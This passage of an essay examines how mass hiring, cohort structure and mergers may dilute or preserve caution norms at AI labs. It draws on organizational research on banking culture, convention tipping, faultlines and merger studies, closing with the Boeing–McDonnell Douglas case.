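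That defense also limits the original claim. The University of Zurich, where the first team worked, had already said in a summary of the 2014 study that the results could not establish a dishonest culture in banking generally. The evidence consists of a result from one large bank, some support from 80 employees of other banks, and a failure to find the same thing in a sample almost five times as large at a different kind of bank. Cultures probably vary between banks, but this evidence would not justify anyone at an AI lab in distrusting a recruit from finance.

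Even if the first result is correct, its implications for people who change jobs are unclear. The bankers were honest until someone reminded them of their work. If their dishonesty came with the role, a banker who joins an AI lab and begins to think as a lab employee might leave most of it behind. The insurance study suggests instead that habits stay with the person. Collins also notes that a few survey questions have a trivial influence compared with months among colleagues, so a failed priming experiment doesn't show that workplaces leave people unchanged.

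### What recruits might bring to an AI lab

None of these researchers tracked anyone who moved to an AI lab, so any account of what recruits bring to one is inferred from the kind of work the recruits did before.

An engineer from a big consumer technology company has probably learned to release changes often, try them on a small share of users first, and judge them by numbers such as sign-ups or time spent in the app. This is a fairly careful method for ordinary software. If a change makes the app crash for the 1 percent of users who have it, the engineer can reverse it before it reaches the rest. The method works less well when harm is rare or hard to count. If a new model would give one user in a million real help in planning an attack, a trial with 100,000 users would most likely include no such person, and if it did, that person's use would be counted as a success.

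Engineers hired from large technology companies may know precautions that a group of researchers never had to learn. These companies commonly write up serious outages to find out what went wrong, require a second person to approve changes to important code, and restrict who can copy sensitive files. A lab that worries about the theft of its models needs people with these habits, whatever they think about the long-term risks of AI. Such hires could make the lab more careful about security but less careful about releases.

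Many advocates of AI safety would like labs to adopt a habit from finance: putting the burden of proof on the person who wants to go ahead. Trading firms and banks usually cap the losses that a trader can risk, and a trader who wants to exceed the cap has to persuade a risk manager. But traders are also paid to take risks, and they may come to see a limit as an allowance to use up. A recruit with that attitude might try to get as close as possible to a lab's safety threshold.

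The recruit's old job may therefore matter more than the old employer. A former trader and a former risk manager from the same bank could easily disagree about a launch. Cohn and colleagues found more cheating in core business units, which included traders and asset managers, than in support units such as risk management. Rahwan and colleagues did not find this difference in their samples.

Recruits from rival labs know the work best. They may have run tests for dangerous abilities that their new colleagues are only starting to design, or seen a safety problem that the old lab never made public. They also do much the same job as before, and Dokko and colleagues found the penalty among people in that position. They cite psychological research showing that people are most likely to misapply what they know when two situations look alike but differ underneath. For example, two labs may both run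 what they call safety evaluations, but one treats a bad result as a reason to stop and the other adds a warning. A recruit from the second lab might take months to notice the difference, while someone from a bank would have to ask what the term meant before starting work.

### People who left because they disliked the old norms

All of this assumes that employees resemble the companies they left, but some left because they didn't. An engineer who quit a technology company after managers repeatedly overruled its security reviewers could be more cautious than most people there or at the lab they join. The former Meta employees at OpenAI may include some who enjoyed Meta's pace and others who wanted to get away from it. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal raised a similar problem about the start of a career, which was whether banking makes people dishonest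 or dishonest people choose banking.

This objection still applies to the insurance study. Dokko and colleagues corrected for the company's choice of whom to hire, but not for why the applicants wanted to leave their old jobs. The objection is weaker for the merger study, because the advisers hadn't gone looking for a new employer. Its results should therefore apply better to an acqui-hire than to people who joined one by one. Advisers could still choose to quit after a merger. In the working paper, 12.5 percent of the purchased firms' advisers left, compared with 0.5 percent of the buyers', though Dimmock and colleagues found no sign that these departures biased their results.

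People can also dislike an employer's norms and still keep its habits. Someone may resent a company's growth targets and still know only that company's way of running a launch. Dokko and colleagues describe such routines as things people can follow without reflection. Recruits' reasons for leaving are probably a better guide to what they will argue for in a meeting than to what they will do under a deadline when nobody has called a meeting.

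A lab could test whether dislike of a former employer's norms makes recruits more cautious by comparing recruits who resigned from a big technology company with recruits the same company laid off from similar jobs. The laid-off recruits had much less say in leaving. If both groups raised concerns and delayed releases about equally often, dislike of the old norms would not be making much difference. If those who resigned were clearly more cautious, a lab would learn more from asking applicants why they left than from looking at where they had worked.

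## How the number and pace of newcomers shift a firm's norms

One engineer who keeps the habits of an old job will hardly change a lab of several thousand people, but several hundred who arrive in the same year might, even if each holds those habits loosely. Researchers have studied the effect of the number of newcomers since the early 1980s, using staff records, experiments and computer simulations. None of their data come from AI labs, and some of the most useful work contains no data.

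### The spread of start dates

In a 1983 essay, the organizational theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer argued for organizational demography, the study of how the mix of tenure, age and background in a workforce affects its behavior. Pfeffer's central point was that this mix, including the gaps between people's start dates, is a property of the group rather than of any one person. Pfeffer was especially interested in length of service, and thought its distribution could help explain turnover, conflict and innovation.

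The distribution of employees' length of service matters as well as the average. Suppose the members of one team of four have served for one, three, five and seven years, while another team has two people who have served for one year and two who have served for seven. Both teams average four years. But everyone in the first team has a colleague who joined within two years of them, while the second consists of two pairs, one hired six years after the other. People who join together often form ties because they tend to go through the same training and early crises, and because they need contacts and don't yet have any.

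Wagner, Pfeffer and O'Reilly (1984) studied turnover among 599 top managers at 31 Fortune 500 companies between 1976 and 1980. They measured how far apart the managers in each group were in age and date of entry. Turnover was higher in groups where these distances varied more and in companies with poor financial results. Of the two differences, only age predicted which individuals left. Managers who were older, or unlike their colleagues in age, were more likely to leave.

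In *Work Group Demography, Social Integration, and Turnover*, O'Reilly, Caldwell and Barnett (1989) looked for what links differences in tenure to turnover. They studied 79 people in 20 work units and measured social integration, which is roughly how strongly group members feel drawn to work together toward a shared goal. Units whose members varied more in tenure were less integrated, and less integrated units lost more people. The members most distant from the rest of the group were the most likely to leave. Age, by contrast, affected turnover directly, whether or not the unit was well integrated.

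The sample is very small, since the comparison is in effect between 20 groups with about four respondents each. The result also appeared only when the researchers measured integration for the group as a whole, not when they used each person's own sense of belonging. Pfeffer probably wouldn't have seen this as a problem, because he argued that these effects occur at the group level, but a skeptic could fairly object that the researchers tried two measures and only one showed the effect.

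Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) found a similar pattern in another study of executives, which followed the top teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years. Mixed teams had higher turnover, though the study measured differences in education, military service and career experience as well as tenure. *The Longitudinal Effects of Group Tenure Composition on Turnover* found that managers who had spent their whole time in groups of mixed tenure were more likely to leave, but the mix at any given moment generally made no difference. If labs are similar, a year of rapid hiring could keep driving people out after the hiring has slowed.

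All these studies measure who leaves, and none measures what the remaining people think is careful enough. Lawrence (1997), in *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, objected to this style of research, which relates a demographic variable to an outcome without examining the process connecting them. A spread of tenure might cause departures because cohorts dislike each other, or the arrivals and departures that produce the spread might themselves be disruptive. The usual methods can't distinguish between these explanations.

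Subject to that caution, two inferences about labs are plausible. A gap in start dates probably reduces contact between veterans and newcomers, so the newcomers learn less. The gap can also isolate the veterans. In a team of ten where eight people joined this year, the two veterans are in the minority and may be the ones who leave.

### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how hiring can dilute a lab's caution. Suppose every employee has a caution score between 0 and 1, where someone at 1 would always delay a release for an unfinished safety test and someone at 0 never would. The lab's existing staff average 0.9, and newcomers, most of them from faster-moving companies, average 0.4.

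Three quantities determine what happens next:

- g is the gap between the firm's average norm and the newcomers' norm, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.
- s is the newcomers' share of the enlarged staff. If the staff doubles in a year, s = 0.5.
- k is the part of the gap that a newcomer closes in a year, which makes it a measure of socialization. At k = 0 newcomers learn nothing, and at k = 1 they end the year indistinguishable from the incumbents.

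By the end of the year, each newcomer has moved up by kg and remains (1 − k)g below the incumbents, who haven't moved. Since newcomers make up a share s of the staff, the firm's average falls by s(1 − k)g. If the following year's recruits also start at 0.4, the gap they face is

g(1 − s(1 − k)).

With s = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.75, so the gap shrinks by a quarter every year, from 0.5 to 0.375, then to 0.281 and 0.211. Adding the newcomers' 0.4 to each year's gap gives the firm's average for that year.

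| Average caution score, staff doubling every year | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After one year | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| After two years | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| After three years | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

In every column, only one employee in eight after three years was there at the start. Yet one version of the lab has lost nearly all of its distinctive caution and another has kept most of it. Headcounts alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether mass hiring has diluted a norm. Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024 implies an s above 0.6, higher than in the example, but nobody outside the company knows its k.

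The middle column also shows that losses build on each other. Recruits in the second year learn from an average that the first year's recruits have already lowered, so the norm they partly absorb is weaker. If the doubling never stopped, the average would eventually reach 0.4 for any k below 1. The formula also works in the other direction. If the incumbents start at 0.4 and the newcomers at 0.9, as might suit the worried recruits whom Hao describes arriving in 2021 and 2022, the lab becomes steadily more careful.

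In this model, slower growth protects a norm only if it raises k. A lab that grows eightfold in nine years instead of three takes in newcomers who make up about 21 percent of its staff each year. If k stays at 0.5, its average ends at 0.59, slightly below the 0.61 of the lab that took three years, because it goes through more rounds of hiring and nobody in the model learns anything after their first year. Slower growth plausibly does raise k, since the slow lab has about four incumbents for every newcomer and the fast lab has only one. If that difference raised k from 0.5 to 0.9, the slow lab would end at 0.81.

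The model assumes that nobody leaves, that everyone has equal authority, and that incumbents never learn from newcomers. It also assumes that every recruit starts at the same score and mixes evenly with everyone, which is not how an acquired team behaves. The average score may also be the wrong measure of a lab's caution. If any one reviewer can block a release, the lab is as careful as its most careful reviewer, and if a single director decides, only the director's score matters.

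### A simulated firm

In *Keeping the Faith*, Harrison and Carroll (1991) built a fuller model and simulated it on a computer. They gave each employee a number between 0 and 1, the level of enculturation, for how fully that person has taken on the culture management wants. The number measures only fit with that culture, so a firm whose managers wanted recklessness could score as highly as one whose managers wanted care. As the simulation ran, they tracked the average level and how widely employees varied around it.

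Three processes change these numbers:

- Entry. The growth rate and the number of vacancies determine how many people join. The program draws newcomers at random from a pool of applicants with varying levels of fit, and a more selective firm draws from the better-fitting part of the pool.
- Socialization. Management pulls each employee toward its ideal, while coworkers pull each employee toward their own average. Newcomers are the most impressionable, and the pull weakens the longer someone has served.
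- Exit. Everyone has some chance of leaving, and people who fit badly have a higher one. Harrison and Carroll call this extra departure rate alienation.

In an article for Stanford's business school, LaPlante (2006) described the last of these as colleagues or managers ignoring the misfit, or handing out unpleasant assignments, until the person quits.

Their main finding was that simulated cultures tended to settle at a steady level under many conditions, including rapid growth and high turnover, which runs against the usual worry about growth. This can happen in the worked example if, instead of newcomers learning from a drifting average, the lab's leaders pull everybody, old and new, halfway toward 0.9 every year. The staff still doubles annually and recruits still arrive at 0.4. After one year the average is 0.78, as it was with k = 0.5, but the two cases then separate. With the leaders'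 pull, the average is 0.74 at the end of the second and third years, and it settles at about 0.73 however long the doubling continues.

Leaders with a fixed standard can teach that same standard to every intake, whereas coworkers can pass on only the norms they have, so each diluted cohort teaches the next one a little less. Turnover can also help, since in Harrison and Carroll's model the people who leave are disproportionately those who fit worst, and their replacements are most easily influenced when they first join. In James March's model of organizational learning, published the same year, some turnover can also improve what a firm knows.

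A stable culture isn't necessarily a strong one. In the modified example, the average levels off well below 0.9, though it would have settled at 0.82 if newcomers had made up only a fifth of the staff each year. A culture can stabilize this way during fast growth only if the firm stays selective while hiring quickly, managers keep teaching at the same rate even as each has more people to teach, and the people who leave are those who fit poorly. Each condition is harder to meet for a lab that needs to fill a thousand jobs by the summer. The time that Dario Amodei says he spends on culture is at least an attempt to keep up the teaching.

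In this model, a misfit is anyone far from what management currently wants. If executives decide that the lab should ship faster, a founding employee who scored 0.95 under the old ideal might score 0.5 under the new one. The same processes that preserved the founders' norm would then remove it, as newcomers learned the new standard and veterans became uncomfortable enough to leave. Mass hiring speeds up this shift, which starts with the change in what management wants.

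When Carroll and Harrison applied the model to mergers, Carroll told LaPlante, the strongest effects came from selective hiring, socialization by management, and alienation. That list doesn't include influence among coworkers, which is the only kind of influence in the first version of the worked example and the only kind that most people who complain about dilution have in mind. Carroll also advised caution about using the result as a guide to management, because it depends on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. The same caution applies to all of this work, since a simulation can show that fast growth and a stable culture are compatible but not that real managers socialize employees as steadily as simulated ones do.

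### Measuring socialization from email

Knowing whether a real firm resembles the first or last column of the table requires measuring k. Surveys measure it poorly because new employees know what they are supposed to say about the company's values. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) instead analyzed 10.24 million internal emails from a midsized technology firm, comparing the language each employee used with the language their correspondents used in return.

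They focused on the style of the messages and largely ignored the subject. Using a standard dictionary that sorts words into categories such as pronouns, swearing, and expressions of certainty or emotion, they calculated how closely each person's mix of categories matched that of the colleagues they wrote to. They repeated this every month to track each employee's cultural fit over time. Someone who arrives from a bank and writes formal messages to people who joke and swear would start with a low fit, which would rise if their writing became less formal.

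The curves differed between people who stayed, people the firm dismissed, and people who resigned. Employees who adapted quickly in their early months were less likely to be dismissed but no less likely to quit. Those who quit had often fitted in well at first and then drifted away from their colleagues' language. Fit also predicted how well people did at the firm.

This supports two parts of the simulation. Socialization happens fast enough to observe, and people who fit badly leave at higher rates, although here the firm dismissed many of them. Socialization also varies a lot from person to person, so using a single k for a whole cohort is a simplification. The people who learned the culture but later drifted from it and quit don't fit any model in which people learn the culture once and keep it. Something changed later, possibly their own opinions or the company.

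Writing style may have little to do with caution. A recruit could pick up a lab's slang in a month and still believe that an unfinished test counts as a pass, while a blunt outsider who never learns the lab's style might be its most careful employee. The insurance adjusters Dokko and colleagues studied seemed to keep their old habits for years, which is a reason to suspect that recruits change their tone sooner than their working routines. A lab could measure caution more directly by checking its launch records for how often people ask for more time, and how long each cohort of recruits takes to ask as often as the veterans.

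### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Conventions may not change as smoothly as averages do. If people follow a practice mainly because others do, it can survive a fair number of dissenters and then collapse when a few more join them. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) traces this idea to Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, in which each person adopts a behavior once a large enough share of their peers has done so, and one adoption can therefore trigger the next.

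Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced such a collapse in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members worked in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody knew how large the group was or had a reason to care what the whole group did, but every group soon settled on a single name.

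The researchers then added confederates who persistently used a different name and made up 15 to 35 percent of each group. In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25 percent, the old name survived. A few people tried the new name and later switched back, and by the last round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary members were using it. In the five groups where the minority was 25 percent or more, the new name took over. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent won over 72 to 100 percent of the others, and one of 31 percent won over everybody. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

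In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, the largest minority that failed to change its group's convention was 21 percent of the group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. The Information estimated that former Meta employees made up about 20 percent of OpenAI, but we can't use the experiment to judge whether that share was safely below a threshold or a few hundred hires short of one. Centola and colleagues also warned that 25 percent was not a universal value.

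Unlike the confederates, who all followed a script to promote the same name and never give in, people who used to work for the same company may disagree about what was good about it. Perhaps a third of OpenAI's former Meta staff would argue for a Meta-style launch, or almost none would. Only those who argued for it would count toward a critical mass.

The names were also arbitrary, so participants had no reason to prefer one for the face as long as they all used the same one. People at a lab do have reasons to prefer one norm to another, whatever their colleagues do, because a faster release brings in revenue and a slower one might prevent harm. Those reasons could reduce the size of the minority needed to establish a norm that the business already favors. In a supplementary analysis, Centola and colleagues gave their simulated people a bias toward the established convention, and the required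 minority grew only slightly. They did not report the effect of a strong commercial incentive to adopt the new convention.

In the experiment, anybody could be paired with anybody, as Centola and colleagues specify in their supplementary materials, but staff at a lab mostly deal with their own team. If a lab of 1,000 has 200 people from one former employer, and 150 of them work in a product group of 250, people from that employer make up 20 percent of the lab, but 60 percent of the product group and under 7 percent of everyone else. The convention about launches could change in the product group while research carries on as before.

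The size of the minority needed to change a convention also depends on how much people remember. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose a name based on their recent encounters, and a memory of about a dozen encounters best matched what the participants did. If people remember fewer than five, a smaller minority is enough. At a lab that grows as fast as Anthropic, many people have little experience of the old convention. They have nothing to give up, and they may assume that whatever they first see is how things have always been done.

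Other estimates of the critical mass vary widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports figures from 3.5 to 40 percent. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) extends the earlier theory to interactions in groups as well as pairs, and finds that the critical mass can then become tiny. This version may fit a lab better because launch meetings are group interactions, but the finding is a mathematical result about simulated people.

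Norms do seem to have thresholds for change, though no single percentage applies everywhere. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) let people's preferences shift gradually, so that each participant had to weigh the benefit of breaking with a norm against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 percent of their experimental societies. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming.

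That last finding bears on both sides of the argument about newcomers. A lab that discourages disagreement protects its current practices, whether they are cautious or hasty. Long-serving staff can also be a committed minority. Anthropic's early employees are now a small share of its staff, but if they agree with each other and don't give way, they could have disproportionate influence, especially as several of them run the company.

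### When differences coincide

Two labs that hire the same number of people from the same places can still develop different norms if they distribute those people differently. Lau and Murnighan (1998), in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines*, explained this with the geological metaphor of a faultline, a dividing line that appears when several differences, such as tenure, former employer and job, coincide. A faultline may go unnoticed for years until some pressure makes it active. At a lab, that pressure might be a launch date that leaves too little time for safety tests.

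Two hypothetical four-person launch teams illustrate how differences can coincide. Each team has two veterans and two newcomers, two researchers and two product managers, and two people from universities and two from a large technology firm.

| Member | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Veteran, researcher, from a university | Veteran, researcher, from a university |
| Second | Veteran, researcher, from a university | Veteran, product manager, from the technology firm |
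| Third | Newcomer, product manager, from the technology firm | Newcomer, product manager, from a university |
| Fourth | Newcomer, product manager, from the technology firm | Newcomer, researcher, from the technology firm |

Team A divides into two pairs whose members share all three traits with each other and none with the other pair. In Team B, any two people share exactly one of the three traits. A diversity report would describe the two teams identically. One way to measure a faultline is to find the split into subgroups that accounts for the largest share of the difference between members. The best split accounts for all of the difference in Team A but only a third of it in Team B.

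Suppose a safety test is unfinished on launch day. The newcomers in Team A both learned at the same company that a release can go out and be fixed later. Both are responsible for the date, and neither has seen this lab postpone anything, so each confirms the other's view that waiting would be odd. The veterans are just as united, and the argument quickly becomes one about researchers and product people. In Team B, the new product manager can ask a colleague who does the same job, came from the technology firm, and has been at the lab long enough to know what it does about unfinished tests. That colleague can probably teach the norm more persuasively than anyone else could.

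In the worked example's terms, a faultline lowers k. Scattered hires have to learn from incumbents, while a cohort that shares an origin, a function and a start date can rely on what its members already know. A faultline also makes the newcomers act more like Centola's confederates, since people who talk mostly to each other are more likely to reach one view and hold to it. So 50 recruits from one company who join the same product group in the same month could change a lab's conduct more than 50 recruits from 50 companies who join over two years.

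Lau and Murnighan also pointed out that more diversity can weaken faultlines, because when everyone differs from everyone else, there are no camps to join. A lab that recruits from banks, universities, hospitals and the civil service as well as from Google may therefore pass on its norms more easily than one that recruits only from Google, even though its newcomers have less in common with each other and perhaps with the founders.

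Their article proposed a theory but did not test it. Closely knit cohorts also may not always endanger an existing culture. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, simulated firms in which every member influences every other, with more weight on ties between people who are culturally alike. The culture was more stable when influence ran mainly within entry cohorts. This may be because newcomers who mainly influence each other have little effect on the veterans. A lab divided in this way could keep its founders' caution for years among the people who already had it, while people outside that group made the launch decisions.

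## What happens when two work cultures are merged

An acquired team is an extreme case of a faultline. Both its members and the people they join already have a complete way of working that has served them well so far. Research on combining such groups comes from laboratory experiments and studies of mergers between ordinary companies. These studies mostly measure speed, cooperation or share prices, and hardly ever safety.

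### A merger in the laboratory

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created firms of two students each and then merged them. Both students in a firm had the same 16 photographs of offices. Each round, the experimenters showed one student, the manager, eight of the photographs in a particular order. The manager described these aloud, and the other student, the employee, had to pick out the same eight in the same order. They swapped roles every round, and both earned more if they finished quickly.

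At first this took a lot of talking. One pair described a photograph as two men and a woman looking at computers that seemed to show PowerPoint charts, then went on to the ties and the woman's hair. After several rounds the manager only had to say "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth. Weber and Camerer used this shorthand as a simple stand-in for culture because colleagues shared it and outsiders couldn't follow it.

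After 20 rounds, one randomly chosen firm took over the other. Its manager kept the old employee, gained one from the other firm, and described photographs to both at once. All 11 merged firms slowed down. The first merged round took 130 seconds on average, and the first five averaged 111 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before the merger. Control groups of three who had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener doesn't explain the slowdown. By the last five rounds, the merged firms had nearly recovered, averaging 61 seconds. Weber and Camerer recorded only times, with no separate count of errors.

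The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the manager's shorthand, who now had to sit through explanations meant for someone else. One manager kept mentioning the coffee mugs in a photograph that the new employee knew as "cupboard in back". When the new employee found the right picture and asked about the cupboard to make sure, the manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

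Participants underestimated how long the merged firm would take. Before the merger, they saw both firms' full records and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. They guessed 69 seconds on average, but the true figure was 86. Afterwards they tended to blame the people from the other firm. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees of the acquired firms rated their old managers 6.7 and their new ones 4.8. Employees of the acquiring firms rated their managers 7.3 and the newcomers 6.2, although they recognized that the newcomers had the harder job.

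All this happened even though the participants wanted the same thing and had no reason to care what anyone called a photograph. A lab and a startup could have a similar misunderstanding over a word like "cleared". Suppose the startup's engineers call a model cleared when it has passed the automated tests, while the lab's staff mean that a named reviewer has signed off. A message from one team that the model is cleared for Thursday would then mislead readers on the other. In the experiment, such a mistake was obvious at once and delayed the participants by only a few seconds. At a lab, people might not notice it until after the release, and each team would then probably think the other careless or obstructive.

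### Four outcomes for an acquired team

Teams that understand each other can also disagree about how much caution is enough. In 1988 the management scholars Afsaneh Nahavandi and Ali Malekzadeh described four possible outcomes for an acquired firm's culture, depending on whether its staff want to keep that culture and whether they find the buyer's attractive. The last column of the table applies their scheme to caution norms, which they didn't discuss.

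| Outcome | What the acquired staff want | What happens | What it could mean for a caution norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | To keep their own culture and adopt parts of the buyer's | Both sides change a little, and the team keeps much of its identity | The startup accepts the lab's rule on who can stop a launch, and the lab copies one of the startup's checks |
| Assimilation | To adopt the buyer's culture | The team gives up its old ways | The startup takes on the lab's norm, whether that is stricter or looser than its own |
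| Separation | To keep their own culture and avoid the buyer's | The two cultures continue side by side | How much testing a product gets depends on which team built it |
| Deculturation (loss of both cultures) | Neither culture | The team drops its old ways without adopting new ones | Nobody knows what colleagues expect, so people fall back on the written policy or the deadline |

The buyer also has a preference about how the cultures combine, which in this theory depends on how far it tolerates different cultures and how closely related the two businesses are. Most of the stress comes when the two sides want different outcomes. For example, a lab might expect assimilation from a startup whose founders agreed to the sale because they thought they would be left alone.

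Assimilation would be a loss if a hasty lab bought a careful startup, though people who worry about newcomers usually hope for it. Assimilation can also be shallow. *Managing cultural integration in cross-border mergers and acquisitions* (Denison, Adkins and Guidroz, 2011) describes a British retailer whose employees went along with the values of the corporation that bought it, although the two cultures never really combined.

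The four outcomes concern the acquired firm and largely ignore changes in the buyer. Denison and colleagues also present a scheme by Philip Mirvis and Mitchell Marks that covers both. In an absorption, the acquired firm changes a great deal and the buyer hardly at all. In a "reverse acquisition", the buyer adopts the ways of the firm it bought. Denison and colleagues warn that mergers that begin as absorptions and turn into reverse acquisitions are likely to run into problems. Critics of acqui-hires at AI labs fear something similar, and many people believe it happened at Boeing.

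### Why agreement saves effort but discourages testing

Avoiding culture clashes altogether may have drawbacks for a lab, because a shared culture has costs as well as benefits. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents an economic model in which a firm's culture consists of shared beliefs and values. In the model, people who share them delegate more, monitor each other less, work harder, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time lobbying, but they also experiment less and collect less information.

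A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A lab must either release a model now or wait, and only one choice is right. The director is 80 percent sure that waiting is right. If the team leader agrees, the director can delegate the decision and expect the right choice 80 percent of the time. If the leader is instead 80 percent sure that releasing is right, the director expects the leader to choose correctly only 20 percent of the time, and will therefore keep the decision or watch the leader closely. A leader who is told to wait will probably also put little effort into the extra safety work, because the leader sees only a 20 percent chance that waiting is right.

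Now suppose a test could settle the question for certain. Its value to each person is the chance, in that person's own view, that it would correct a wrong decision:

| Who decides | Value of the test to the director | Value of the test to the team leader |
|---|---|---|
| Either, and both favor waiting | 20% | 20% |
| The director, who favors waiting, while the leader favors releasing | 20% | 80% |
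| The leader, who favors releasing, while the director favors waiting | 80% | 20% |

When the two groups disagree, the one that doesn't get to decide has a strong reason to want a test, because each expects the evidence to prove the other wrong. Neither group has much reason to run a test when they agree.

The model therefore implies that when two internally united but differing firms merge, the result is less delegation, weaker effort and slower coordination, but more monitoring, experimentation and information gathering. The last three make up much of a safety team's work. A founding group that agrees AI is dangerous may see little point in testing a shared assumption about where the danger lies, and a newcomer who doubts that assumption gives them a reason to check it.

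The table also suggests that this benefit is limited, because the person who decides values the test at only 20 percent in every row. Disagreement won't lead to more testing unless the people who don't make the decision can insist on it. A lab that hires skeptics but gives them no say over launches would get a culture clash and few extra tests.

In a later model, *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) show that people may also uphold norms that go against their own beliefs, especially in organizations that are attractive to belong to. After a merger, a lab's staff might keep insisting on finished tests long after most of them had stopped seeing the point, or hurry each other toward a launch that nearly all of them privately worried about.

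### Evidence from real mergers

Chatterjee, Lubatkin and colleagues (1992), in *Cultural Differences and Shareholder Value in Related Mergers*, surveyed the top managers of recently acquired firms about how much their culture differed from the buyer's, and compared the answers with the buyer's stock market gains. Gains were smaller when managers perceived greater differences. The relationship was strong and held after the researchers allowed for the firms' relative size and how tolerant of other cultures the buyer seemed to be.

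Weber and Camerer point out several weaknesses in such surveys. Managers who left after a bad merger may never fill in the questionnaire, and those who stayed may remember the firms as more alike than they were if the merger went well. Their own experiment avoids both problems, but it uses pairs of students instead of companies.

Larger reviews have found more mixed results. Günter Stahl and Andreas Voigt's *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* (2008), a meta-analysis, statistically combines the results of 46 earlier studies covering 10,710 deals. Cultural differences had different and sometimes opposite effects on how well the staff came together, whether the firms achieved the expected gains from combining, and shareholder value. These effects also depended on how related the businesses were, which aspects of culture differed and how the studies were designed. Culture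 explained only a small part of how well the firms integrated.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating company culture with national culture. *Meta-analyses of culture's consequences for acquisition performance* (Rottig, 2017) combined 24 samples covering 5,496 acquisitions and found that differences in company culture were consistently associated with worse performance, while differences in national culture could help or hurt. *Mars-Venus Marriages* (Chakrabarti, Gupta-Mukherjee and Jayaraman, 2007) found that buyers in more than 800 cross-border deals did better over three years when the two countries' cultures were further apart. *Lost in Translation?* (Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi) found the opposite for the two companies' combined gains around the announcement of a deal.

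Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that firms from distant cultures may have more to learn from each other, or that buyers may approve such deals only when the business case is unusually good. They also discuss Arjen Slangen's study of Dutch acquisitions, which found that cultural distance helped when the buyer left the acquired company fairly independent and hurt when it integrated the company closely. Slangen relied on managers' opinions of how their deals had gone, so this is only suggestive. If the same holds for company cultures, differences between them would tend to hurt acqui-hires, because the buyer usually wants the staff to work on its own products.

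The bigger difficulty in applying their findings to caution norms is that these researchers studied performance. A merger that ended an expensive safety habit might look like a success for years by their measures, as long as nothing went wrong.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In August 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its main American rival, in a share swap that Airways Magazine puts at $13.3 billion. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to a popular account, the merger led to the crashes by replacing a culture of engineers with one of accountants.

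Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, describe McDonnell Douglas as emphasizing financial performance, while Boeing had put engineering quality first. After the merger, Boeing's Phil Condit led the combined company, but Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became its president, and another McDonnell Douglas executive became chief financial officer. Stonecipher later served as chief executive and said the intent had been to change Boeing "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Boeing also moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, away from the engineers who designed its airliners, and Larcker and Tayan write that senior executives then communicated less with the leaders of the airliner division.

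Cynthia Cole, a Boeing engineer for 32 years, described the old caution norm in WBUR's *For Boeing, A New CEO — And The Same Unresolved Issues* (2020). Cole had to sign paperwork before a flight, and "if I wasn't ready, I didn't sign off", so the flight waited until the problems were fixed. Cole said the norm changed with the merger, and that this was part of the reason for the engineers' 40-day strike. Cole had also led the engineers' union, which was a party to that dispute.

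On the same program, the sociologist Leon Grunberg, who has co-written two books on Boeing's workforce, compared the 777 and the 787. For the 777, launched in 1995, Boeing put engineers and production workers in the same teams, and the plane took five years and cost about $5 billion. For the 787, designed from 2003, Boeing outsourced major parts, including the wings, and the plane took eight years and cost about $32 billion by one estimate Grunberg recalled. The comparison shows that Boeing organized its work differently after the merger, but most of the damage Grunberg describes was to budgets and schedules.

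Some observers made these complaints long before the crashes, so hindsight can't explain all of them. Kay (2003), in *Boeing and a dramatic change of direction*, wrote that Boeing had changed when it acquired McDonnell Douglas. In Crosscut's *Coming to grips with a changed old friend* (2009), the analyst Richard Aboulafia argued that McDonnell Douglas "effectively used Boeing's money to buy Boeing" and that the new company had taken power away from its engineers.

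Kay's article also complicates the idea that the old Boeing was cautious. When a director asked what return Boeing expected on the 747, its largest and riskiest project, nobody would give a figure, and Kay writes that Boeing bet the company on the plane. The engineers were careful about safety but worried far less about whether a project might bankrupt the company. Stonecipher's financial discipline corrected this, but critics say it also weakened the engineers' care about safety.

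It is much harder to link the merger to the crashes, since 14 years passed before Boeing announced the 737 MAX. Larcker and Tayan begin their account of the plane with competition from Airbus, which introduced the A320neo in December 2010. The A320neo used 15 percent less fuel, and American Airlines told Boeing it meant to buy hundreds of them unless Boeing could offer something comparable. Designing a new plane would have taken Boeing five to nine years, while modifying the 737 would take three to five.

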